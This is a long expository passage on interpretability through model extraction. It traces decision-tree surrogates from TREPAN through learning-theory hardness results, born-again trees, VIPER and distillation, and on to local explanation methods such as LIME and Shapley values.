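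Craven's promoter networks, which draw on many of the 57 positions in the sequence, are closer to majority than to parity. But their weights are not equal, so an m-of-n test captures only part of what they compute. An idealised case suggests how much. Suppose a model adds up many independent yes/no features, each on half the time, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answers yes when the sum is above average. By the normal approximation, an m-of-n test on all the features agrees with this model on about 83% of inputs. The best such test leaves out the third of the features with the lowest weights and agrees on about 89%. The remaining errors depend on the exact mix of features, so each further node corrects only a few of them. (TREPAN's promoter trees also levelled off at about 89%, but this is a coincidence, since the real features have four values and the real weights follow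 no such pattern.)

A theorem about influence generalizes this point. A feature's influence is the chance that the answer changes when that feature is redrawn at random. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, build on an earlier result that every small tree has an influential feature. If a tree with s leaves computes a function of uniformly drawn yes/no features, and its two answers are equally common, some feature has an influence of at least 1/(2 log2 s). For 32 leaves, that is 0.1. In the majority function on 57 features, each feature has an influence of only about 0.05, so no tree with 32 leaves can match it exactly. The same holds for any network on such features whose two answers are equally common and whose features all have an influence below 0.1.

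### Faithful under every distribution

All these figures depend on how the inputs are distributed. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a shallow tree exists whatever the distribution. They fix a two-class model and a set of tests that the tree may use. The tests must be simple in a technical sense (finite VC dimension), which thresholds on a fixed number of features satisfy. They prove that exactly one of these statements is then true:

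1. Under some distribution, trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the model.
2. Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no formula based on the desired accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

The theorem rules out models in between, whose trees would need to be deeper for higher accuracy but at a predictable rate, because any guaranteed rate implies that a constant depth is enough.

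With single-feature tests, the diagonal boundary falls under the second statement. The staircase worked because the inputs were spread evenly. The closer the inputs cluster to the diagonal, the finer the steps must be just to do better than chance. The exchange-rate network, whose predictions were mostly near zero, had this problem. But if x1 and x2 always differ by at least 0.1, the third statement applies, and the nine-node staircase is right on every input.

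However, a tree of the fixed depth can be far too large to read. Any model with 57 yes/no inputs satisfies the third statement, because a tree of depth 57 can test them all. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how to find the trees they prove exist.

### The guarantee Craven was looking for

Craven turned to learning theory to find out how the work of extracting a tree grows with the fidelity required. In the theory's standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an unknown function from a known class labels examples drawn from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases, whatever the function and the distribution. The algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, the size of the function,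 1/ε and 1/δ. In extraction, the network is the function, so ε is the permitted loss of fidelity.

Bshouty's 1993 result came closest to what Craven needed. The algorithm uses membership queries and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, it submits a hypothesis and receives an input on which the hypothesis is wrong, if there is one. A network cannot answer an equivalence query, but testing the hypothesis on enough random inputs can replace the query. Bshouty's algorithm can then learn any decision tree over yes/no features in polynomial time.

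However, the algorithm returns a circuit with three layers of AND and OR gates, not a tree, and turning that circuit into a small tree is a separate problem. Craven thought such circuits might be reasonably readable. He was more concerned about the running time, which depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly. For the majority function on 57 features, that tree has 3 × 10^16 nodes.

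Kearns and Mansour show that a program much like C4.5 can reach any accuracy by growing its tree, as long as some available test always does slightly better than guessing, however the inputs are reweighted. The tree may get very large, though. Bressan and colleagues prove a related bound on depth. If a single test can always reach 60% accuracy, their bound guarantees 95% only at a depth of more than 100.

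Craven concluded that agnostic PAC learning was a better standard for extraction. It requires the algorithm to return a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the lowest in its class, again with probability at least 1 − δ, and it doesn't assume that any tree can match the network. If the class consists of all trees with at most five nodes, the user gets a tree almost as faithful as the best in that class, however faithful that is. Because the user chooses the size first, the definition of success includes comprehensibility.

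T2, a tree-learning algorithm by Auer and colleagues, already met this standard by finding the best tree with two levels of tests. With d levels, n features and m cases, the method takes on the order of n^d · m^(d−1) · log m steps. For 57 features and 10,000 cases, n^d · m^(d−1) is about 3 × 10^7 for two levels and 6 × 10^24 for five.

Craven proved no such guarantee for TREPAN and left open what assumptions would make one possible. Another obstacle is that PAC guarantees require inputs drawn from the true distribution, not from an estimate like TREPAN's instance model.

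### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) answered a question open since the 1990s in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*. Suppose a tree with s internal nodes exactly computes a function of n yes/no features, where s is at most proportional to n. An algorithm may query the function on any input and draw random examples from a distribution D. It must return a tree with at most s nodes that disagrees with the function on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.

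They prove that for some fixed ε above zero, an algorithm that always does this in polynomial time would give a fast randomised algorithm for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. Thousands of other problems reduce to SAT, and few computer scientists believe a fast algorithm for it exists.

The proof starts from another hard problem, vertex cover. Given a street map, one has to find the smallest set of junctions that includes at least one end of every street. Koch and colleagues give each junction a yes/no feature and define a function that answers yes only when the two ends of one street are on and everything else is off. Consider the path through a tree on which every test finds its junction off. If this path tested neither end of some street, the input for that street would reach the same leaf as the input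 with everything off, although the two need different answers. The junctions on the path must therefore cover every street, and a small tree contains a small cover. (The full proof enlarges the function so that the size of the cover dominates the size of the tree, and extends the argument to trees that make some mistakes.)

The theorem holds even if the algorithm receives D and the function in full, with the function already written as a tree. Reading a network's weights can't remove the difficulty in general, because the hard part is compressing a known function.

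*Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that the problem remains NP-hard in the worst case even if the tree may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor, such as two, although the permitted error ε depends on the factor. The fastest known algorithm without a tight limit on size dates from 1989. It takes n^O(log s) time, where n is the number of features and s is the number of leaves in the smallest tree, and the tree it produces can be about that large too. With 57 features and a smallest tree of 32 leaves, 57^(log2 32) is about 600 million, ignoring the constants hidden in the O.

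### What queries can and cannot do

For inputs drawn uniformly, the problem is much easier. To see why queries help, suppose that a network with 100 yes/no features outputs yes when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on. A tree with three internal nodes matches it exactly, but no single-feature test has any information gain, so a program that chooses its first test by gain can't tell which features matter. With queries, one can flip one feature of any input and see whether the output changes. It always changes for x1 and x2, and never for the other 98. TREPAN uses queries only to label its samples and doesn't make this comparison.

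Blanc and colleagues base their algorithm on influence, which such comparisons measure. Always testing the most influential feature is not good enough. For some functions that a tree with s leaves computes, the resulting tree has to grow to roughly s^(log s) leaves before it does any better than guessing. But they prove that a good first test always exists among a short list of the most influential features, so their algorithm tries each of them. It returns a tree with at most s leaves whose disagreement with the network is within ε of the best possible for that size. The running time is

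Õ(n²) · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)),

where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. This is almost polynomial, and it meets Craven's agnostic standard for trees of any chosen size. *Open Problem* (2022) asks whether a truly polynomial algorithm exists.

Users seldom care about uniform inputs, though, and these inputs lowered TREPAN's fidelity on half of Craven's six tasks. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) cites a general result by Feldman on agnostic learning. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, queries can speed up such learning for a fixed distribution, but not when the algorithm has to work for every distribution. This makes sense, because a model's answers to inputs that never occur, like the impossible cases in the telephone task, may be unrelated to its answers to inputs that do.

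*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a safer way to use an assumed distribution. Its algorithm for decision trees uses queries and a sample of real inputs. With high probability, it returns either a tree that is nearly the best of its class on the real inputs or no tree at all, and it does return a tree if the real inputs follow the assumed distribution. The algorithm tests whether any simple function, such as a small tree, would output "yes" noticeably more often on real inputs than on assumed ones. The two distributions may differ in ways that don't affect such functions. TREPAN has no comparable check on its instance model.

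Another approach is to use the network's internal activations instead of treating it as a black box. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) considers a network that in effect computes a tree. It assumes that, for any path from the root, a weighted sum of the activations shows whether an input has followed that path. Under this assumption, its algorithm recovers the tree in polynomial time if the inputs are uniformly distributed. For other distributions, the time also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. This is compatible with the hardness theorems, whose trees are deep. Boix-Adserà successfully extracted trees from networks trained to learn a tree, but there is no reason to expect most networks to compute a small one.

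The number of queries needed is separate from computing time. Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, study how many labels an algorithm must query to determine the labels of all n points in a set exactly. For a tree with a fixed number of leaves, each with its own label, the number is of order d + log n, where d is the number of features. With only two classes, as in most extraction tasks, it can be of order n, because a tiny leaf may be hidden among points of the other class. This matters less for fidelity, since missing a leaf that holds one point in a million lowers fidelity by only a millionth.

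### What hardness means in practice

A worst-case theorem shows that no fast algorithm succeeds on every function, including functions built from difficult street maps. It doesn't establish whether a good tree is hard to find for a particular heart-disease network with a few dozen features, and its ε may be much smaller than the 5% or 10% that a user would tolerate. The theorem does explain why TREPAN and its successors rely on search rules without guarantees, and it means that a disappointing tree is weak evidence that no better one exists.

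Estimating a tree's fidelity is much easier than finding the best tree. If a tree agrees with the network on about 90% of 1,000 fresh cases, its true fidelity is probably within two percentage points of 90%, however it was found. Only complete agreement is hard to confirm. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed that deciding whether a tree matches an ensemble of trees on every input is NP-hard.

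Despite the theory, one can often search exhaustively for small trees. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that faster computers have encouraged exact algorithms for optimal trees, and the 2026 survey points out that these would work on a model's outputs as well as on true labels. An exact search can separate the two causes of low fidelity, at least on the sample it uses. If even the best tree of a given size does badly on that sample, a better search won't help. In a related problem, where a tree answers the easy inputs and passes the rest to a black box, *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) reports that exact search showed little room for improvement over simpler ways of growing trees.

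Recent applications suggest that size is often a serious problem too. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as a neural controller in 78.3% of test states, although the controller's choice was almost always among the tree's top three. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A computer can check trees of that size, but they are too large for a person to read in full.

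## How did later methods improve on TREPAN's trees?

In their 1999 working paper *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik wrote that rule extraction had made less of an impact than it should have after nearly a decade of active research. Yet a number of trends had made readable descriptions of complex models more important than ever. They criticized the field's choice of research problems and argued that extraction could still matter to data mining, machine learning and neural-network research if researchers turned to several issues they had commonly overlooked.

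Most later methods kept TREPAN's basic step of labeling inputs with the target model's predictions and fitting a tree to them. They changed where the inputs come from, what the tree looks like, or what kind of model the tree imitates.

### Better inputs to query

Some researchers extracted single trees from ensembles. A hundred decision trees that vote are no easier to understand than a network, even if each tree is readable. In 1996, the same year as TREPAN, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed "born again trees", a method that labels artificial cases with an ensemble's answers and grows a single tree from them.

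Domingos (1998) did something similar for rule sets with a method called CMM. It starts with bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. CMM then generates many artificial examples, labels them by that vote, and runs the learning program once more on these and the original examples. On 26 data sets, the resulting rules kept an average of 60% of bagging's accuracy gain. For instance, if a single rule set is right 80% of the time and the vote 85%, CMM's rules would be right about 83% of the time. But they were typically two to six times as complex as rules learned directly from the data. Users can trade accuracy against complexity by changing the number of artificial examples, though this controls complexity less directly than TREPAN's limit on the number of nodes.

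Krishnan and colleagues (1999) replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting, combining and altering them. They used it to query the network and find prototypes of each class, then gave a selection of these to a standard tree-learning program. Such clear examples should produce small trees, but they probably provide little information about the boundary between the classes, where a tree and a network are most likely to disagree.

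Craven had considered real, unlabeled cases the best inputs of all. Johansson and Niklasson (2009) tested a version of this idea on 26 data sets in *Evolving decision trees using oracle guides*. They used an ensemble of neural networks as the oracle and had it label training cases, test cases or both. The tree-growing program never saw the true classes of the test cases. They compared seven mixtures of data with the training data alone. The training data alone produced the worst trees, and two of the mixtures produced significantly more accurate ones.

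*One Tree to Explain Them All*, a follow-up on 30 data sets, found that single trees were as accurate as the random forest that had labelled the test cases, and that most of the trees were fairly compact. A bank could use this method to get a readable model of the loan applications it already has on file this month. Because every case is real, the method avoids impossible cases like the pregnant men in TREPAN's artificial data. But the tree is fitted to the same cases used to measure its accuracy, so the result doesn't show how accurate it will be on next month's applications.

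Johansson and Niklasson evolved their trees with genetic programming, which searches over whole trees. TREPAN picks one test at a time and never revises earlier choices, whereas genetic programming can score each complete tree on its accuracy and size. Johansson built the extraction program G-REX this way, letting the user decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller tree. In Johansson's experiments, G-REX's rules were significantly more accurate and compact than those of C5.0 (the successor to C4.5), CART and some well-known extraction algorithms.

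### Sampling from a mixture

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, returned to artificial inputs and gave them a better instance model. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. Each component of the mixture is a cluster with its own centre and its own spread along each feature.
2. Start with a single leaf, labelled with the target model's most common answer.
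3. For each leaf, draw n inputs that would reach it, get the target model's answers, and find the single-feature test with the highest gain.
4. Split the leaf whose best test has the highest gain of all.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches its size limit or no test has any gain.

The gain is the reduction in Gini impurity, weighted by the share of cases that reach the leaf. For a leaf where class y has share p_y, the impurity is 1 − Σ p_y², the chance that two random cases from the leaf belong to different classes. In the five-input network, the impurity is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375 at the root, and a test on x1 lowers the average to 0.25. TREPAN splits the leaf that disagrees with the network most, even if no test can reduce the disagreement, whereas the later algorithm compares the gains from the available tests.

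Step 3 needs inputs that satisfy every test on the path to a leaf. Breiman and Shang's method draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that end up elsewhere, which is called rejection sampling. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, it takes about a million draws to collect 1,000 cases there. Bastani and colleagues draw the cases directly. Because each test compares one feature with a threshold, a path always comes down to a range s_i to t_i for each feature i. The chance that component j produces an input within all these ranges is a simple product, so its share of the cases at the leaf is proportional to

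φ_j · Π_i [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)],

where φ_j is the component's overall share, μ_ji and σ_ji are its mean and standard deviation for feature i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm picks a component according to these shares and then draws each feature from the part of that component's bell curve inside the range.

Suppose that patients fall into two equally common groups. Two blood values are both centred on 0 in the first group and on 2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. The first value is above 2 in 2.3% of the first group and 50% of the second, so 96% of the patients at a node with that condition should come from the second group. The algorithm therefore draws their second value mostly from the bell curve around 2. An instance model that treats the two values as independent would still draw half of the second values from the curve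 around 0.

The procedure also avoids the slight distortion in TREPAN's sampling for m-of-n tests, since it draws exactly from the mixture. But the mixture may not resemble the real data, because features are independent within each component and it can take many components to capture correlations. Two yes/no measurements that always agree need only two components, one for "both yes" and one for "both no", but 20 such pairs, each independent of the others, would need 2^20, or about a million. Bastani and colleagues name more expressive input distributions as a direction for future work.

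Their guarantee compares the extracted tree with what they call the exact greedy tree, which the algorithm would grow with unlimited samples. For any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size n for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trees agree on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs drawn from the mixture. The theorem gives no formula for n.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much the exact greedy tree differs from the target model. In the earlier example of a network that outputs yes when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, no first test has any gain, so the algorithm would stop at a single leaf however many samples it drew. The theorem excludes exact ties between tests, but a network that comes close to a tie causes much the same problem. The theorem therefore guarantees stability, meaning that a second run should give nearly the same tree. This is much weaker than the agnostic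 guarantee Craven wanted, which compares the result with the best tree of its size.

In practice, the trees became more stable with more samples. On a diabetes risk prediction task, two runs chose the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes when each used 2,000 samples per node, and at 67% when each used 20,000. For born again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

Bastani and colleagues' method had higher fidelity than CART on all 12 further combinations of data set and target model. For two-class problems, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which combines the share of the target's positive answers that the tree reproduces with the share of the tree's positive answers that match the target's. The gain was largest on the smallest data set, of 97 prostate-cancer patients, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.900 for a random forest. For a neural network on breast-cancer data, it rose only from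 0.949 to 0.956. The comparison didn't include TREPAN, which had already drawn inputs directly for each node two decades earlier, so it doesn't measure how much the mixture improved on TREPAN's instance model.

The diabetes tree also helped find a fault in the random forest it approximated. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk for anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest and the data showed the same pattern, so the tree's approximation had not introduced it. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year and might have received advice on lowering their risk. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it would pass over patients because earlier care had helped people like them.

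### Other kinds of tree

The ExTree algorithm in Dancey's *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008) keeps TREPAN's artificial inputs but returns to ordinary single-feature tests, which are easier to read than m-of-n tests but less compact. Dancey also developed versions with a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed answer. One of them, ExLMT, uses logistic regression, which classifies a case by a weighted sum of its features. For the diagonal boundary from the previous section, a tree needs nine ordinary tests to reach 95% fidelity, while ExLMT needs only a single leaf with the formula x1 − x2 > 0.

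Another version, ExMT, puts linear formulas in the leaves and can imitate networks that predict numbers, which few earlier methods could do. A tree with a fixed number in each leaf needs 29 leaves to follow the line y = x between 0 and 1 with a typical error of 0.01, while a tree with formulas needs one. On 16 data sets, Dancey found that the new algorithms could extract trees that predicted better than trees grown directly from the data and still closely matched the network's predictions. But the reader has to interpret weighted sums, which people already found difficult in networks.

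A separate line of research used the same fitting step to make models faster. In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression, in which a small neural network learns from artificial cases labelled by a large ensemble. The small network is still opaque, but it takes less memory and runs faster. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed this into distillation in 2015. The small model, or student, learns the probabilities that the large model, or teacher, gives to all the classes, whereas TREPAN's queries return only the winning class. Dividing the teacher's scores by a "temperature" makes these probabilities more even. If the scores for three classes are 10, 5 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and nearly zero. At a temperature of 5, they become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student can learn that the second class is a more reasonable mistake than the third.

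Frosst and Hinton (2017) used distillation to train a soft decision tree, in which each node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of going right. Every case therefore goes down both branches, weighted by their probabilities. The output changes smoothly with the nodes' weights, so ordinary network training can adjust all the nodes together instead of choosing one test at a time. On handwritten digits, a soft tree with eight levels got 94.5% of test images right when trained on the true labels and 96.8% when trained on the probabilities from a network that got 99.2% right. But each of the 255 nodes has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, about 200,000 weights in total. Displaying a node's weights as an image shows roughly which strokes it responds to, but the image is much harder to interpret than a test like "cholesterol exceeds 200".

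In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal and Schiffer avoided sampling. They look for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as an ensemble of trees on every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% under any distribution. This is possible because they can read the ensemble's thresholds, which divide the input space into cells where the ensemble's answer is constant. The algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the smallest tree for each box of neighbouring cells. It tries every threshold that splits the box in two and looks up the smallest trees for the two parts.

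If nine trees each test one of the nine conditions used earlier to draw a five-step staircase, and the majority wins, their thresholds cut the square into 5 × 6 = 30 cells. There are 315 boxes to consider, and the smallest exact tree has nine internal nodes. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features, and the tree may grow too. For example, if 57 trees each test a different yes/no feature and the majority wins, the exact tree is far too large to use. An exact tree is therefore useful only when the ensemble happens to have a small equivalent.

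### Training the network to suit the tree

Wu and colleagues (2018) changed the network being explained, using a method called tree regularisation. During training, they fit a tree to the network's current predictions and measure the average number of tests a case passes through. They train the network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to this average path length. The path length jumps whenever the tree changes shape, which ordinary training can't handle. A second, small network therefore learns to produce a smooth estimate of it from the first network's weights.

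The penalty counts the tests a person would have to follow for a typical case, so it reflects the effort of reading a tree better than a count of nodes does. Tree regularisation also addresses the first cause of low fidelity from the previous section, that no small tree matches the network. However, Craven's objection to special training still applies. The method does not help a hospital that already has a network, and a strong penalty may reduce the accuracy that made the network worth using.

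### Trees that take over the controls

A control policy, such as Craven's elevator network, chooses an action in each state of a system. As with that network, some disagreements between an extracted tree and the policy matter far more than others, and once the tree is in control, its actions determine which states come next.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, deals with both. It builds on an earlier algorithm called DAGGER and repeats the following steps:

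1. Let the current controller run the system and record the states it reaches. The network is in control the first time, and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these cases to all those from earlier rounds.
4. Resample the collection so that states where a mistake could be costly appear more often.
5. Grow a new tree with CART.

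At the end, VIPER returns the best of the trees. Steps 1 and 2 come from DAGGER and teach the tree how the network would act in situations that the tree itself has brought about. Step 4 is new. It gives a state s the weight

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the value if the network also chooses the first action.

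Suppose a network steers a car through 100 recorded states. In 98 of them the road is straight, and the network's action is worth 10 and the worst alternative 9.9. In the other two, the road runs beside a cliff, and the values are 10 and 0. The straight-road states have weights of 0.1 each, totaling 9.8, and the cliff states have weights of 10 each, totaling 20. After resampling, the cliff states make up about 67% of the data instead of 2%. A tree that is wrong only in the two cliff states has a fidelity of 98% but loses 20 units of reward. A tree that is wrong in ten of the straight-road states has a fidelity of 90% and loses one unit. With equal weights, CART would prefer the first tree.

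The weight is based on the worst possible action, even if the tree is unlikely to choose it. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10 even if the tree only confuses the first two. This can't happen when there are only two actions, as in the elevator.

Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound for a version of the algorithm called Q-DAGGER. If the average weighted error is ε per step, the loss of total reward over T steps is at most about Tε. The bound for DAGGER multiplies this by the largest loss of reward that one mistake can cause, which may grow in proportion to T. Q-DAGGER's advantage depends on the learned policy being accurate in the critical states, since ε includes the weights. The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so it doesn't cover VIPER itself.

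VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed perfectly on Atari Pong (given the positions of the ball and paddle instead of pixels), a simplified Pong, and cart-pole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart.

The purpose was to obtain a controller that a computer can verify. In simplified Pong, the field is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step. To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The tree and the ball's movement can both be written as linear inequalities, so a standard solver can search for a counterexample. The solver found one, even though the tree had scored perfectly in play, and making the paddle slightly longer eliminated it. Such a proof makes the tree safer to use in place of the network,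 but it doesn't show whether the network would ever lose.

Later researchers found several weaknesses. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER grows trees too large for a person to work through. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that a direct search can find a better balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted controller performs badly if a tree can't approximate the network well. One response was to train a mixture of trees, each for its own region of states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this mixture matched the network more closely than VIPER did and earned more reward. However, a reader then has to understand several trees and the rule that chooses between them.

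### What trees achieve in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied extraction to harder control tasks, with mixed results. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed trees up to 1,024 leaves. On most tasks, the trees earned about as much reward as the networks they came from. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated running robots, they earned much less, probably because even 1,024 leaves were too few. The trees for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, never used more than 340 leaves, whatever the limit.

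Later trees have not always had higher fidelity than Craven's. His four-node elevator tree reached about 90%, while the power-grid tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* reached only 78.3% with 99 internal nodes. But the power-grid network chooses among 219 actions and the elevator network had only two, so matching the power-grid network 78.3% of the time may well be the greater achievement.

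Even a tree that closely matches a network in each state can behave differently over time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balanced a pendulum by applying a smoothly varying force. Given the same states, the tree produced forces close to the network's. But each leaf can output only one fixed force, so the tree's output jumped whenever the pendulum crossed a threshold. When the tree controlled the pendulum, the force switched rapidly back and forth, which could wear out the motor on a real machine. Using formulas in the leaves, as Dancey's trees do, might reduce the problem.

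In several of these experiments, the tree did better than the network. The power-grid tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. One likely reason is that the network had not finished learning and still chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Testing the network with its highest-ranked action every time would show how much this randomness matters. Trees also beat their networks at landing a simulated spacecraft in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, and at the video game Ms. Pac-Man in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). Better performance is useful to someone who needs a controller, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the network, as Zhou argued about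 rules that outperform their network.

*SPOT* (2025) argues that imitation can be the wrong way to get a good tree. Suppose a network drives along a narrow short cut that requires very precise steering. A small tree that copies it will leave the road, while a small tree trained only for reward might learn to take the longer, wider route. *SPOT* therefore optimises the tree directly for reward, without a teacher. This tree may well drive better, but it can't be used to explain a network because it was never fitted to one.

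## How did explanation move from the whole model to a single prediction?

When a complete description of a model is too complex to understand, a small tree may still describe part of what the model does. Craven suggested this in his thesis but didn't test it. To see what a model predicts in one context, a user could hold some features constant and let TREPAN vary only the others. In the five-input network, holding x1 on leaves a tree with one node, 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, instead of two. Similarly, a doctor could examine a network's predictions only for women with high cholesterol.

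LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), published in 2016, explains a single prediction rather than the whole model. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the target model on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs. This simple model is a local surrogate, meant to describe the target only near that input. TREPAN's tree is a global surrogate, which covers all the inputs the target is likely to receive.

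### Where LIME came from

The citations connect LIME only loosely to Craven's work, though LIME looks like his suggestion carried out twenty years later. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN paper once, under related work, in a group of three publications that fit a readable model to another model's predictions. They contrast LIME with this group because the earlier methods approximate the other model globally.

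Their companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), cites Craven and Shavlik twice, to make much the same two points. It divides methods that treat the model as a black box into those that learn from its predictions, with TREPAN as an example, and those that alter inputs and observe how its output changes. It lists LIME as doing both. TREPAN also generates inputs, but the companion paper doesn't mention this. Neither paper refers to Craven's idea of describing part of the input space, or borrows anything specific to TREPAN, such as m-of-n tests. The citations show that Ribeiro and colleagues knew TREPAN as an early example of the general approach, but not that they developed LIME from it.

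The other two of the three publications are more closely linked to LIME. One is *Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models* (2015), by Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues, including Sameer Singh, who helped develop LIME.

The other is *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009). They explained a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as each feature increases. Some classifiers output only a class and so have no such gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second, smoother classifier to the first one's answers and used its gradient. They pointed out that the first classifier can label as much data as needed, which also makes TREPAN possible, but they didn't cite Craven.

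Two of their examples show what a global list of important features can miss. In the first, a classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. The explanations distinguished one of these species from versicolor by its smaller petals and the other by its larger ones. In the second, a model predicted whether molecules cause mutations. Epoxides, a type of chemical group, usually raised the predicted risk, but not in steroids. Chemists already knew of this exception, but nobody had given the model this information.

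Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this work was based on an intuition about locality similar to their own, and they used a version of it as a baseline in their experiments. They objected that gradients are hard to interpret when a model is very confident, because the gradients are then close to zero, and that the second classifier still has to imitate the first one everywhere.

Explaining a prediction by altering its inputs goes back at least to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), who measured a feature's contribution by ignoring its value and seeing how much the prediction changed. The LIME paper doesn't cite that paper, but it does cite a successor, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), which explains where the earlier method fails.

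The same problem occurs with the five-input network. The network assigns an input with x1, x2 and x3 on and x4 and x5 off to class y (an output of 1). If we ignore x1 by averaging over both of its values, the output falls from 1 to 0.5, so x1 gets a contribution of 0.5. If we ignore x2, the output stays at 1, because x3 and "not x5" still hold. The same happens with x3 and x5, so all three get a contribution of 0 and appear irrelevant, although the input would not belong to y if any two of them changed.

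Štrumbelj and Kononenko dealt with this by considering every subset of features. Let Δ(S) be the expected output when only the features in S are known, minus the expected output when none are. The contribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · (Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)),

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, s is the size of S, and n is the number of features. This is the average change in the expected output when we learn the value of feature i, over all the orders in which we might learn the features. It is also the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint payoff fairly among players.

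For the input above, with all 32 inputs equally likely, x1 contributes 0.406, and x2, x3 and x5 contribute 0.115 each. The total is 0.75, the difference between this output (1) and the average output (0.25). The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the contributions by averaging over randomly chosen feature orders.

### Why one prediction can be easier to explain

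Ribeiro and colleagues argued that it is hard to find a readable description that matches a complex model everywhere, but often feasible to find one that matches it near a single input. The companion paper gives the example of a model that classifies the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. That prediction is easy to explain, even if nobody can explain everything the model has learned about sentiment.

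The diagonal boundary from the discussion of tree size shows how a good global surrogate can fail locally. A nine-node tree with a five-step staircase matches the target on 95% of the unit square, but all its errors lie where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.1. This band makes up 19% of the square, so inside it the tree is wrong 0.05 / 0.19 = 26% of the time. Someone whose loan application narrowly failed would be in the band, where the tree is least reliable. The linear formula x1 − x2 > 0 has no errors in the band or anywhere else on the square. If the boundary were curved, no single line would fit all of it, but a different line could fit well near each point.

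### How LIME explains a prediction

For a document or an image, LIME works as follows:

1. Describe the input by simplified yes/no features that people can understand. For text, each feature is the presence of a word, even if the model itself turns words into long lists of numbers. For an image, each feature is the presence of a superpixel, a patch of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies by removing some of the words or greying out some of the patches. LIME picks at random how many to keep, then which ones.
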